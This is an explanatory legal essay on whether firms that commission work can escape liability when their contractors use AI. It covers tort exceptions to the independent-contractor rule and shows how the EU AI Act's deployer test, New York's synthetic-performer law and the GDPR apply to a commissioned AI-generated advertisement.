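# How Outsourcing the Use of AI Can Shield the Firms That Commission It

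## The legal position of a firm whose contractor uses AI

Companies and public bodies outsource much of their work, from haulage and cleaning to medical checks and legal research, to contractors that increasingly use AI to do it. When the AI causes harm, liability could fall on the contractor that ran the software, the company that developed it, or the customer that commissioned the work and profits from it. The customer's liability depends largely on older outsourcing law, which judges developed in disputes over builders, hauliers and doctors, and which mostly favours the customer.

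Suppose a retailer hires a delivery firm to deliver parcels to its customers. The delivery firm subscribes to an AI scheduling tool that gives each driver a route and a time for every stop. The schedules are too tight. A driver employed by the delivery firm speeds to make the last few drops and hits and seriously injures a pedestrian. The retailer never asked how the delivery firm planned its routes and has never heard of the tool.

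The retailer is the principal, the firm or public body that commissions work and benefits from it. (Agency lawyers use the word more narrowly, for someone whose agent acts under their control.) The delivery firm is the contractor, a separate business hired to deliver a result and largely free to choose its own methods. It made the tool choice, which is the decision whether to use AI for a task and which system to use. It is also the operator, because it runs the tool from day to day, though a delivery firm could instead hire a logistics consultancy to do its planning and operate the software. The outcome of such a case depends on who chose the tool, which is easy to answer here, and on three harder questions: who owes the duty, what the principal is still responsible for, and who pays in practice.

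### The argument that whoever runs the AI should answer for it

An operator-based rule places duties or liability on whoever runs an AI tool. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for one in *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, June 2026). They cite a German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the facts themselves. They also cite Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a discount that the airline later withdrew. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and lost. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their mistakes. If it could avoid that liability by replacing the writers with software, it would have a reason to do so even when the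 software was worse. Schneier and Sanders consider it acceptable that their rule may make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable.

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, proposing that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for the model's actions as if they were the deployer's own, in criminal as well as civil law and regardless of fault. It argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm is fully responsible for it, because that party then spends money on reducing the harm instead of on paperwork to look blameless.

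Both proposals deal well with a firm that tries to blame its own software, but neither deals with the retailer. In the examples that Schneier and Sanders use, the business that runs the AI also deals with the public and takes the profit. In the delivery case, the delivery firm runs the AI, while the retailer deals with the public and takes the profit. Because the delivery firm deployed the tool, the rule makes that firm liable and gives the pedestrian no claim against the retailer. The comparison with human workers does not help her either, because a company that hires a separate delivery business is not ordinarily liable for how that business's staff drive. If a human dispatcher had drawn up the same schedule, the pedestrian would have had the same claim against the delivery firm.

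The gap is older than AI, but an operator-based rule would leave it open and might make it more attractive to firms. A retailer would answer for the scheduling tool if it ran the tool in-house, but not if its contractor ran the identical tool. This would recreate the incentive that worried Schneier and Sanders, with firms hiding behind a contractor instead of a chatbot.

The forum post has a further difficulty. Its reason for choosing the deployer is that the deployer can best prevent the harm, and this is not always true. If the retailer insists on half-hour delivery windows and docks the delivery firm's pay for every late parcel, the retailer may be the one that could most easily have prevented the accident. It is also unclear who "deploys" a tool that a software vendor hosts and a delivery firm merely subscribes to. (Under the EU AI Act the deployer is whoever uses a system under its own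 authority for professional purposes, which here would be the delivery firm.)

### Why the retailer usually owes the pedestrian nothing

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is vicarious liability, which means liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them. It makes the delivery firm answerable for its driver, but not for the tool as such. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains why in a summary of the Legal Statement on AI harms, issued in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers who set out how English law applies to new technology. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else could be vicariously liable. The pedestrian has to find a careless person or company: the driver who sped,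 the dispatcher who ignored complaints about the schedules, or the manager who bought the tool without testing it.

Vicarious liability normally does not extend beyond the delivery firm, because under the independent-contractor rule a principal is generally not liable for the wrongs of a contractor it does not control. The Ninth Circuit's *4.14 Independent Contractor*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, defines such a contractor as someone who works for another without being subject to the other's control over "the manner and means of performing the services". Section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts contains the same rule. The Restatements are summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners. Their sections are not binding until a court adopts them, as many courts have.

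In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld the rule in England in a difficult case. More than a hundred people had sued Barclays Bank over sexual assaults that they said a self-employed doctor had committed while examining the bank's employees and job applicants. The bank required the examinations, and according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) it also arranged the appointments and supplied the report form. Two lower courts held the bank vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. As Redmond and Cross (2020) recount in *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*, the judges found that the doctor was in business on his own account. He had a portfolio of clients, received no retainer and could turn work down, and the court likened him to the people who audited the bank's books and cleaned its windows. A delivery firm with its own vans and staff and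 several customers is more clearly independent than the doctor was. One that worked for a single retailer and could not in practice refuse a job would be harder to treat as independent, because the courts look to the substance of the relationship, whatever the contract calls it.

The first argument for the rule is that the retailer does not control how the routes are planned, so only the delivery firm can guard against bad planning. Road accidents are also a normal risk of haulage, not of selling shoes. The delivery firm knows that risk better, can insure against it and can add the premium to its price, so the retailer pays for the risk in advance. Redmond and Cross add that a clear rule lets businesses and their insurers know who is liable for whom. They also reply to the argument that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it. They say that Barclays benefited from the doctor's work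 only as a travelling sales executive benefits from a taxi, and that nobody thinks the taxi is part of the executive's business.

These arguments work well for a delivery firm that plans its own routes. They are weaker for one that rents its planning software from another company and may understand it little better than the retailer would. The delivery firm can still choose another tool, change the settings or tell drivers to ignore an impossible schedule, so it has some control, but less than the rule assumes. The point about price fails if the delivery firm is uninsured or poor. The legal scholar Glanville Williams dismissed that worry in 1956, arguing that contractors were often far wealthier than the people who hired them and that the occasional insolvent contractor was not a serious enough problem to justify complicated rules. Lady Hale answered him in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland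 v Essex County Council* (2013), writing that such arguments "scarcely apply in today's world", where large organisations may outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance.

### When the retailer does answer

A Minnesota court said in 1937 that the general rule was "primarily important as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions", which Haynes Boone's *Construction law practice tip land lessor liable for negligence* quotes in a footnote with some approval. The Restatement (Second) lists the exceptions in sections 410 to 429, and four kinds matter for the retailer.

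The pedestrian's most promising argument is retained control. Under section 414, which the Illinois Courts' *55.02 Construction Negligence* (2015) reproduces for use with juries, a principal that keeps control of any part of the work must exercise it with reasonable care. The Texas Supreme Court adopted the section in *Redinger v. Living, Inc.* (1985). According to a later judgment that Syfert excerpts, it held that the hiring company owed a duty because it had kept the power to decide the sequence of the work and to forbid dangerous ways of doing it. A retailer that tells a delivery firm to get the parcels out by Friday has asked for a result, but one that sets the sequence of drops, feeds half-hour windows into the firm's scheduling tool and fines it for lateness has come close to directing the order of the work. Illinois courts may require more. Esposito, in *A Court's Silence Broken*,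 traces the general rule in that state to the principal's lack of control over the "operative details", and setting delivery windows alone might not amount to control over those details.

Under this exception, the more closely a retailer supervises its contractor, the more control it retains and the more it can be liable for, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to supervise less. One commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* said negligence law in general has the same problem, since a company that investigates its model's risks creates evidence against itself. The commenter took this as a reason to prefer liability without fault.

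The retailer also has to choose its contractor with care. If it doesn't, it is liable for its own fault rather than the contractor's. In a 1954 judgment that Alexi excerpts, a California court described the duty as selecting a competent contractor and providing for precautions "in the contract or otherwise". This kind of claim became more important in American haulage in May 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck struck his vehicle on an Illinois highway. The broker C.H. Robinson had hired the trucking company. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026) reports that the justices unanimously allowed him to sue the broker under state law for negligent hiring, which some lower courts had thought a federal transport statute ruled out.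 Chalos Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Broker Negligent-Hiring Claims Survive Preemption* (2026) notes that the trucking company had only a "conditional" federal safety rating, because of deficiencies in driver qualifications, vehicle maintenance and crash rate.

Montgomery has not yet won. The justices sent the case back to the lower court, and Colodny Fass point out in *Two Supreme Court Decisions, One Direction for Transportation & Logistics Litigation* that a victim must still prove negligence. The case suggests that ignoring a published safety rating could be costly for the retailer, but it does not address software. Scheduling tools have no public safety rating, and a retailer that checked the delivery firm's licence, insurance and crash record could plausibly argue that it had taken reasonable care. The pedestrian's claim would be much stronger if the retailer had seen complaints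 about the schedules and renewed the contract anyway.

The exception for dangerous work will help her less. Section 416 of the Restatement (Second), which Hall Approved excerpts from a judgment adopting it, covers work likely to create a "peculiar risk" of physical harm unless someone takes special precautions. The principal is then liable for the contractor's carelessness even if the contract demanded the precautions. But in a comment that the Arizona Court of Appeals (1966) relied on, the drafters excluded ordinary negligence, such as the excessive speed or defective brakes that anyone who hires a trucker must realise may cause a collision. The newer Restatement (Third) does not help her either. Its section 58 applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and a 2026 decision of the New York State Courts quotes the definition, under which the activity must be highly dangerous even when everyone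 takes care and must not be "one of common usage". Driving a van is a common activity, and speeding in one is still ordinary negligence when an AI tool makes the driver hurry.

That leaves the non-delegable duty, a duty whose breach the principal answers for even when it hired someone else to perform it. The principal may pass on the work but not the responsibility. Woodland is the leading English case. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex. The teacher and the lifeguard worked for an independent business that the education authority had hired. The UK Supreme Court held that, if they had been negligent, the authority was in breach of its own duty to the child. Lord Sumption set out five features of such cases:

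1. The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, as a child, a patient or a prisoner is.
2. An existing relationship puts the victim in the defendant's custody or care, and the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect her.
3. The victim has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has handed a contractor an integral part of the duty, along with its own control over the victim.
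5. The contractor was negligent in that very function, and not in some side matter.

The pedestrian's claim fails at the first step because she had no relationship with the retailer. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that an education authority was not liable for the negligence of a taxi firm that took children to school, since the authority's duty was only to arrange the transport. If the schoolchildren could not sue the authority on this ground, a stranger has little chance of succeeding against the retailer.

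The answer reverses when the principal is a hospital. The UK taskforce gives the example of an NHS Trust, a public hospital body, that buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The Trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. In *New tech, old law part 2* (2026), Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that the Trust would probably then ask the developer to contribute to the bill. Whether a principal can outsource its liability along with the work therefore depends a good deal on whom the work is for, because a hospital's patients are in its care in a way that a retailer's neighbours are not.

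Regulation can also create a non-delegable duty. In California, a licensed motor carrier is liable for the negligence of its subcontractors. The court reasoned in a 2015 judgment, excerpted by Alexi, that a carrier could otherwise avoid liability by using subcontractors and would have less reason to supervise them. In the delivery case, that duty would fall on the delivery firm if it holds the licence, and would stop it from blaming a self-employed driver. The retailer would have the duty only if it held the licence itself. Still, the California rule shows that a legislature can impose such a duty on principals if it wants them to be liable for their contractors' tools.

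If any of these exceptions applies, the retailer and the delivery firm may both be liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian may recover her whole loss from either firm, though many American states have restricted this rule. The firm that pays can seek a contribution from the other, and the two may have agreed beforehand which will bear the cost, but such an agreement does not bind the pedestrian. Lord Blackburn said in 1881, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted in Woodland, that a principal with a duty of its own may bargain for an indemnity from its contractor but remains liable to the people who are hurt.

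### Three ways for the retailer to escape

The pedestrian's claim against the retailer fails most obviously because the retailer owes the pedestrian no duty. The retailer chose a reputable delivery firm and did not direct how it operated, driving is not unusually dangerous work, and the pedestrian was not in the retailer's care. Unless the legal rule changed, even a court with every document in front of it would find for the retailer.

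A retailer that does owe a duty may escape liability because nobody can trace what happened. The pedestrian may never learn that software set the van's schedule, let alone that the retailer's penalties for lateness shaped it, and she needs those facts to show that the retailer retained control. The more firms contribute to an outcome, the harder it is to hold any of them responsible, which political theorists call the many-hands problem. AI makes it worse in two ways that Mandagere draws from the taskforce's statement: firms may destroy relevant records or never collect them, and the system's workings may be opaque even when the records survive. English judges can treat a claimant's evidence generously where the defendant's own breach of duty made proof difficult. If the delivery firm should have logged its schedules and did not, that may help the pedestrian's claim against the delivery firm,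 but it probably does little for her claim against the retailer, which had no duty to keep the logs.

The retailer can also escape because the only liable party cannot pay, or is "judgment-proof", as economists and lawyers call it. Lewis Silkin's *Employer not liable for sexual assaults committed by independent contractor* explains that the Barclays claimants sued the bank because the doctor had died in 2009 and his estate had already gone to his heirs. Redmond and Cross stress that earlier claims against the estate might have recovered something. That is a fair defence of the bank, but it does not help people who came forward too late. In the delivery case, a small firm with leased vans and too little insurance could lose in court and close without paying the pedestrian. Joint and several liability protects the pedestrian from this only if the retailer is also liable. Commenters on *We should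 push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* pointed out that deployers could bring about the same result on purpose, by setting up a shell company with no assets to run the model and take on the strict liability.

### Accountability without damages

Damages are one part of accountability, which also includes having to explain what happened, accept a sanction or put things right in some other way. A regulator can sanction a company for a hazard even when the company owes no damages to the person injured. Reed (2025), in *“Controlling employer” under OSHA is not sufficient control under section 414*, gives an example. Under American workplace-safety rules, a general contractor can count as a "controlling employer", which exposes it to penalties for hazards that its subcontractors create. In Illinois, that status does not by itself prove enough control to make the contractor liable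 to an injured person under section 414.

Compensation can also leave the cause of the harm in place. If the delivery firm's insurer settles the pedestrian's claim quickly, the same tool may be producing the same schedules the next morning, and nobody will have had to explain why they were too tight or whether the retailer's delivery windows made them so. A regulator with the right powers could ask the retailer those questions, and could require it to find out which tools its contractors use or to widen the windows, whether or not the retailer was liable to the pedestrian.

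## A commissioned advertisement under the EU AI Act and data protection law

The EU AI Act relies mainly on regulators, who can fine a company before anyone has suffered a loss. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, under Article 3(4), is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity. A firm that is neither usually has no duties under the Act, so a firm that commissions work needs to know whether it is "using" an AI system when its contractor runs one.

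The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) directly address commissioned advertisements. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to tell the audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. Suppose the retailer from the delivery case hires an agency to make a short film about its running shoes. A woman jogs through a park, stops, and says to the camera that she has never owned a more comfortable pair. The agency generated her with a video model, and the film runs without a label.

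### Which advertisements need a label

The legal meaning of "deepfake" is wider than the everyday one, which usually involves a real person's face. Article 3(60) covers AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the invented runner counts, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the retailer's film, a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product. That video does not qualify for the lighter disclosure rules for evidently creative or satirical work. A real product in front of an AI-generated background needs no label, as long as the picture does not mislead people about the product.

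People have to be able to see or hear the deployer's label without special tools by the time they first come across the content, so the deployer cannot rely on the machine-readable mark that the provider's system embeds in the file.

Businesses objected to how much this covers. In *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), EuroCommerce, the European retail and wholesale lobby, gave the example of a living room generated to show off a sofa. It warned that audiences would stop noticing labels if ordinary product pictures carried them. Under the final guidelines, the sofa picture should not need a label in most cases, because the generated room doesn't change how the product looks, but the runner must still be labelled.

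Advertisers have a commercial reason to care about the difference. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* cites research from NYU Stern and Emory University suggesting that disclosing AI use can make an advertisement up to 31.5% less effective. That figure is the top of the range, and a typical label may reduce effectiveness by much less, but the possible loss gives everyone involved a reason to tolerate a missing label.

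### When a client has authority over the AI

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's guidelines, using a system under one's authority means assuming responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used, including its outputs. A deployer does not need technical control over the software, as long as it decides what the system is for and how to use it. Paragraph 13 extends the duty to firms outside the EU that themselves foresee their output circulating inside it.

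Under paragraph 14, employees who follow a company's instructions are not separate deployers. A company also remains the deployer when it brings in contractors or freelancers to operate the system "on its behalf and under its responsibility and control". The most important example for principals is a company that "merely commissions" an advertisement from an agency. That company is not a deployer if it takes no decisions about the agency's use of AI and has no control over it.

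That example was a late addition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, released for comment in May 2026, already contained the rule about contractors and freelancers but no example of commissioned work. It is unclear who asked for one. EuroCommerce's letter is mostly about the definition of a deepfake. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) came closer in its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), which objected to any extension of the duties to "actors whom the AI Act was not intended to address", but its complaint was about a paragraph that encouraged businesses distributing content to inform audiences about AI. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) asked for many clarifications in its *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission in Bezug auf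 einen Entwurf für Leitlinien* (2026), but none were about commissioned work.

The example has some support in the wording of the Act. The definition of a provider expressly includes a firm that has a system developed for it, so the legislature considered commissioning when it defined providers. Yet the definition of a deployer doesn't mention a firm that has a system used for it. It is also hard to argue that a retailer uses software it has never heard of.

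Still, the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. DIHK expects regulators to treat the guidelines as binding in practice, and a retailer facing an investigation would certainly quote paragraph 14. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, would help the retailer less, because it repeats the rule about contractors and freelancers but leaves out the commissioned advertisement.

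### Five ways to make the same film

The retailer could produce its film in at least five ways. The table applies the Commission's test to each of them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tool | Who is the deployer | What the retailer still answers for | Who pays a fine for a missing label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own staff use AI | The retailer | The retailer | The label and the film's content | The retailer |
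| Freelancers use AI under the retailer's supervision | The retailer, or the freelancers with its approval | The retailer | The label and the film's content | The retailer |
| The retailer tells an agency to use AI | The retailer decides whether, the agency decides which system and how | The agency, and probably the retailer too | The film's content, and probably the label | Either or both |
| The retailer leaves the agency free | The agency | The agency | The film's content | The agency |
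| The agency breaks a contract clause that bans AI | The agency, against instructions | The agency | The film's content | The agency |

The supervised freelancers are the easiest outside workers to classify. They may know far more about video models than anyone at the retailer, but they work on its behalf and under its control. A brand therefore cannot avoid the duty by moving its video team onto freelance contracts.

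The case is harder when the retailer instructs the agency to use AI, because control is split. The retailer decides to use AI, perhaps to save money, while the agency picks the model, writes the prompts and edits the results. The Commission defines authority as responsibility for both the decision to deploy and the manner of use, so each could argue that it meets only half of the definition. If both arguments succeeded, the film would have no deployer. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, takes the more sensible view that both can be deployers, each in a different respect. Its example is a client that approves the permitted uses of AI, imposes brand-safety restrictions and signs off the final work, while the agency chooses the tools and applies them. The firm thinks compliance in that case is "very likely to be a joint responsibility".

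Approving the film cannot by itself make the client a deployer. Clients nearly always approve a film before it runs, so hardly any would "merely commission" an advertisement, and the Commission's example would be pointless. A better test is whether the client's instructions concern the AI or only the film. A request for a more cheerful runner concerns only the film, while a request to generate her again with a different AI model and a younger face also concerns the AI. A client that spends an afternoon sitting beside the person writing the prompts has probably become a deployer.

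When the retailer leaves the agency free, paragraph 14 protects the retailer and the agency has to label the film. The agency also has to take proportionate steps to ensure the label reaches the audience, such as putting conditions in its contracts with distributors. But the retailer's marketing department might crop the label out of a properly labelled film. In paragraph 16, the Commission says that firms which only disseminate AI content made by others, without authority over the AI system, are not deployers. It "strongly" encourages these firms to preserve labels but does not require them to. On this reading, the retailer could remove the label without breaching Article 50(4), unless a regulator successfully argued that editing the film gave the retailer authority over how the output was used. The agency might sue for breach of contract if the contract required the retailer to keep the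 label and the agency was willing to sue a customer.

The German advertising federation's description of deployers fits this arrangement even less well. It describes them as companies that use AI to create an advertisement and then publish it or have it published (ZAW, 2026). Here the agency creates the advertisement and the retailer publishes it, so read literally, the description might cover neither. The agency is still a deployer under the Commission's test, because authority over the AI is enough.

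Read literally, the Commission's example excludes a retailer whose contract bans AI, because that retailer has decided whether the agency uses it, but covers a retailer that never raised the subject. That result cannot be right, because authority means taking responsibility for a decision to deploy AI, and the retailer with the ban decided against deploying it. Its position changes if it learns that the runner is synthetic and releases the film anyway, because the agency's choice then starts to look like its own.

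The exemption can also apply again each time the work is subcontracted. If the agency commissions the film from a production company and never asks how that company works, the agency becomes the client that merely commissions, and the duty passes to the production company. Each transfer is consistent with paragraph 14 and is likely to leave the duty with a smaller business.

### Does the test reward not asking?

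A retailer that hires an agency is safest under the Act if it never mentions AI, because writing a detailed AI policy may make it a deployer. Negligence law has the same problem with retained control, where a firm that supervises a contractor more closely takes on more liability.

The duty to label does not disappear, because the agency is itself a deployer, and this weakens the worry considerably. An agency cannot excuse a missing label by saying that the client never asked. If the agency obeys the law, a retailer that asked no questions still gets a labelled film, which may be less effective because of the label. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The retailer benefits from its ignorance only when the agency breaks the law, because it then gets an unlabelled film while the agency faces the fine.

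How much that helps depends on the size of the fine. The Commission gives the maximum for breaches of Article 50 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. A retailer with €10 billion in turnover would therefore face a maximum fine of €300 million as a deployer, while a small agency with €2 million in turnover would face a maximum of €60,000. Actual fines may be far below either figure, and regulators must consider the seriousness of the breach. But leaving the choice of tool to the agency reduces the maximum penalty by a factor of 5,000 for the same film and audience. The agency can add the risk to its price, and even the full €60,000 would be negligible to the retailer.

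Advertisers also remain bound by consumer and advertising law, whoever made the film. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader must not mislead consumers about a product, and an AI label does not make a misleading advertisement lawful. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* gives the example of a celebrity testimonial that carries a correct AI label but still creates the impression of a genuine endorsement. The directive's list of banned practices also covers a trader that commissions someone else to submit false consumer reviews or endorsements. An AI-generated runner who says the shoes are more comfortable than her old pair may come within that ban if viewers take her for a real customer. The drafters of that provision plainly considered firms that commission others, which makes the AI Act's silence about such firms in Article 3(4) look more like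 a choice.

ZAW notes that under German law, competitors and certain associations can also treat a breach of the labelling duty as unfair competition and sue to stop it. Section 8(2) of the German Unfair Competition Act extends liability for an injunction to the owner of a business when someone the business commissioned commits the breach, and German courts have applied that provision to advertising agencies. A rival shoe seller could therefore probably get an order against the retailer, even though the agency was the only deployer. The order would take the film off the air but would not impose an AI Act fine on the retailer.

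These rules cover many cases, but not one in which the film is accurate about the shoes and no false belief about the runner leads anyone to buy a pair. The audience has still watched an invented person without being told. Consumer law may not prohibit this, and Article 50(4) protects the audience only through the agency's duty to disclose. The retailer could have prevented the breach by asking one question before the film ran, but under the Commission's test it had no reason to ask.

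### New York's test of actual knowledge

New York has a narrower law on the same subject. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and Digiday reports that it requires disclosure of AI-generated humans in marketing from June 2026. The statute calls such a figure a "synthetic performer", meaning a digital creation that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable one. The retailer's runner fits this definition. The law applies to a person who produces or creates an advertisement for a commercial purpose, but only if they have actual knowledge that a synthetic performer appears in it. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later violation.

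The agency knows the runner is artificial because it generated her. The retailer's position is less certain. A court could find that a client who only commissions a film "produces" it, since the client pays for the film and often approves the script, or could confine the word to the people who do the work. It is also unclear what the retailer knew. The law requires actual knowledge, which gives the retailer a reason not to find out. Neither a suspicion that the runner looked too perfect nor a failure to ask would normally meet that standard.

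The two laws differ most when the retailer learns only at delivery that the film uses AI. If the agency's delivery email mentions that the runner is AI-generated and the retailer broadcasts the film without a label, the retailer has actual knowledge under New York law and is liable if commissioning counts as producing. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, that knowledge does not make the retailer a deployer, because it did not decide whether or how to use AI. The EU rule is stricter on the agency, which has a duty regardless of what it knew or intended and faces a much larger fine. But it may be more lenient on a client that knows it is publishing AI-generated content.

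### Data protection law and the Lithuanian Covid app

European data protection law makes it much harder for principals to avoid responsibility. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as whoever, alone or jointly with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A firm that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor.

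The choice of tool has little effect on which firm is the controller and which is the processor. In its guidelines on controllers, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes essential means of processing from non-essential ones. Whose data to process, which data, and for how long are essential. The choice of software is usually non-essential, so a controller can leave it to the processor and remain the controller. One of the board's examples is a company that hires a market research firm, gives it the questions, and receives only statistics in return. The company is a controller even though it never sees anyone's personal data.

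The Court of Justice took a similar approach in case C-683/21, decided in December 2023. In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister instructed the National Public Health Centre to organise the purchase of an IT system for registering and monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. Someone presenting themselves as the centre's representative told a company called IT sprendimai sėkmei that the centre had selected it to build an app, and emailed it about matters such as the questions users would answer. The app was available to the public from April until late May, and 3,802 people gave it their data. Its privacy policy named the centre and the company as controllers.

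The centre never bought the app, because it could not get the money, and it had not handled any of the data. The Lithuanian data protection inspectorate still fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre replied that the company was the only controller, while the company said it had merely been the centre's processor.

The court held that a body that commissions an app can be a controller if it helped determine the purposes and means of the processing, even if it processed no data itself, did not expressly agree to the specific processing or the public release, and never acquired the app. Being named in the privacy policy was not enough by itself to make the centre a controller. The relevant facts were that the app served the centre's own purpose of managing the pandemic and that the centre appeared to have helped set its content. The centre would not be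 a controller if, before the app became available to the public, it had expressly objected to the release and to the processing that followed. The judges left it to the Lithuanian court to apply these rules to the facts.

The two laws therefore treat a principal that says nothing very differently. Under the GDPR, the Lithuanian centre was responsible because it had influenced the app and later failed to object. Paragraph 14, by contrast, protects a retailer that says nothing about AI. One reason for the difference is that the GDPR regulates an activity, while the AI Act regulates a tool. A principal that commissions a result nearly always decides the purpose of the work, and often whose data it involves, so it usually meets at least part of the controller test even if it decided nothing about AI.

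The court was more lenient towards controllers on fines. A regulator can fine a controller for processing that its processor carried out, but only if the controller's own breach was intentional or negligent. The controller also cannot be fined if the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or did something the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to. A no-AI clause could help a principal under that rule, at least if it was a real instruction and not boilerplate that everybody ignored.

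Both laws can apply to the same advertisement. Suppose the retailer asks for a film in which a particular footballer appears to wear the shoes, and leaves the method to the agency, which generates him with AI. The retailer has chosen whose image to use and for what purpose, so it is probably a controller, jointly with the agency, and needs a lawful basis for using his image. Whether it is also a deployer under the AI Act depends on how much it decided about the AI. A request for a named footballer without a budget to hire him would be fairly strong evidence that it knew the agency would use AI. If the film harms him, Article 82 of the GDPR makes each controller or processor responsible for the damage liable for all of it, so he can sue the retailer even if the agency cannot pay.

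The film with the invented runner gives rise to no such claim, because it reveals nothing about any identifiable living person. The broad controller test therefore does not apply to it, and the case depends on the narrower test in the AI Act.

### SCHUFA and arguments from a gap in protection

Two days after the Lithuanian judgment, the Court of Justice decided C-634/21, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain her score and to delete some of the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied scores and that its business customers made the decisions.

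Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Separate provisions entitle them to information about the logic involved. SCHUFA maintained that its automated scoring was not a decision, and that it did not make the decision that followed. The lender made that decision, but generally could not explain a score it had bought.

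The court rejected that division of the process. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, firms could get around Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection, because the lender would have no explanation to give and the person could not get one from SCHUFA, which had it.

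SCHUFA placed a duty on the operator, the credit agency that ran the scoring tool, and did not turn the lender into the operator. The judgment therefore does not directly support a claim against the retailer, but the court's method does carry over. When a narrow definition would let two firms each blame the other, the court may read the definition broadly enough to cover one of them.

That argument is weak for an ordinary commissioned advertisement. The agency is a deployer and somebody must label the advertisement, so the audience is protected, though imperfectly. The argument is much stronger for a retailer that crops out the agency's label. The agency has done what Article 50(4) requires, the retailer is supposedly not a deployer, and the public sees an unlabelled deepfake for which nobody is in breach. The argument also has force when the client decided to use AI, the agency decided how,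 and each denies having full authority. Even then, a court would have to find that the client was "using" the system, and judges may hesitate to read that word so broadly when the result is a large fine.

### High-risk systems from December 2027

The deepfake rule is a small part of the AI Act, whose heavier duties concern high-risk systems, including those that Annex III lists for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The EU postponed these duties, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) warns companies not to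 confuse that extension with the timetable for the Article 50 transparency rules.

Article 3(4) defines a deployer for both sets of duties, so the Commission's general account of authority should apply to both. If a city council hires contractors to run a benefits-scoring system on its behalf and under its control, the council will be the deployer. A council that buys finished assessments from a firm free to choose its own methods will want to compare its case to the commissioned advertisement. I don't expect that comparison to be safe, for two reasons.

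The guidelines cover only Article 50. The council would also use each assessment to decide what a particular person receives, so it would be closer to controlling the manner of use, "including its outputs", than a retailer that broadcasts a film.

Article 25, which deals with responsibilities along the AI value chain, does little to settle the matter. It treats another firm as the provider of a high-risk system if that firm puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A council that puts its letterhead on the contractor's assessments has done none of these things. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would prepare guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, and it would be sensible to clarify there whether paragraph 14 applies to high-risk work.

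The GDPR will matter more here than in advertising, because scoring people for benefits always involves personal data. The council decides why the assessments take place and whose data they use, so it will usually be a controller even if the contractor picked the software. It will be responsible for the processing under data protection law whether or not it is a deployer under the AI Act.

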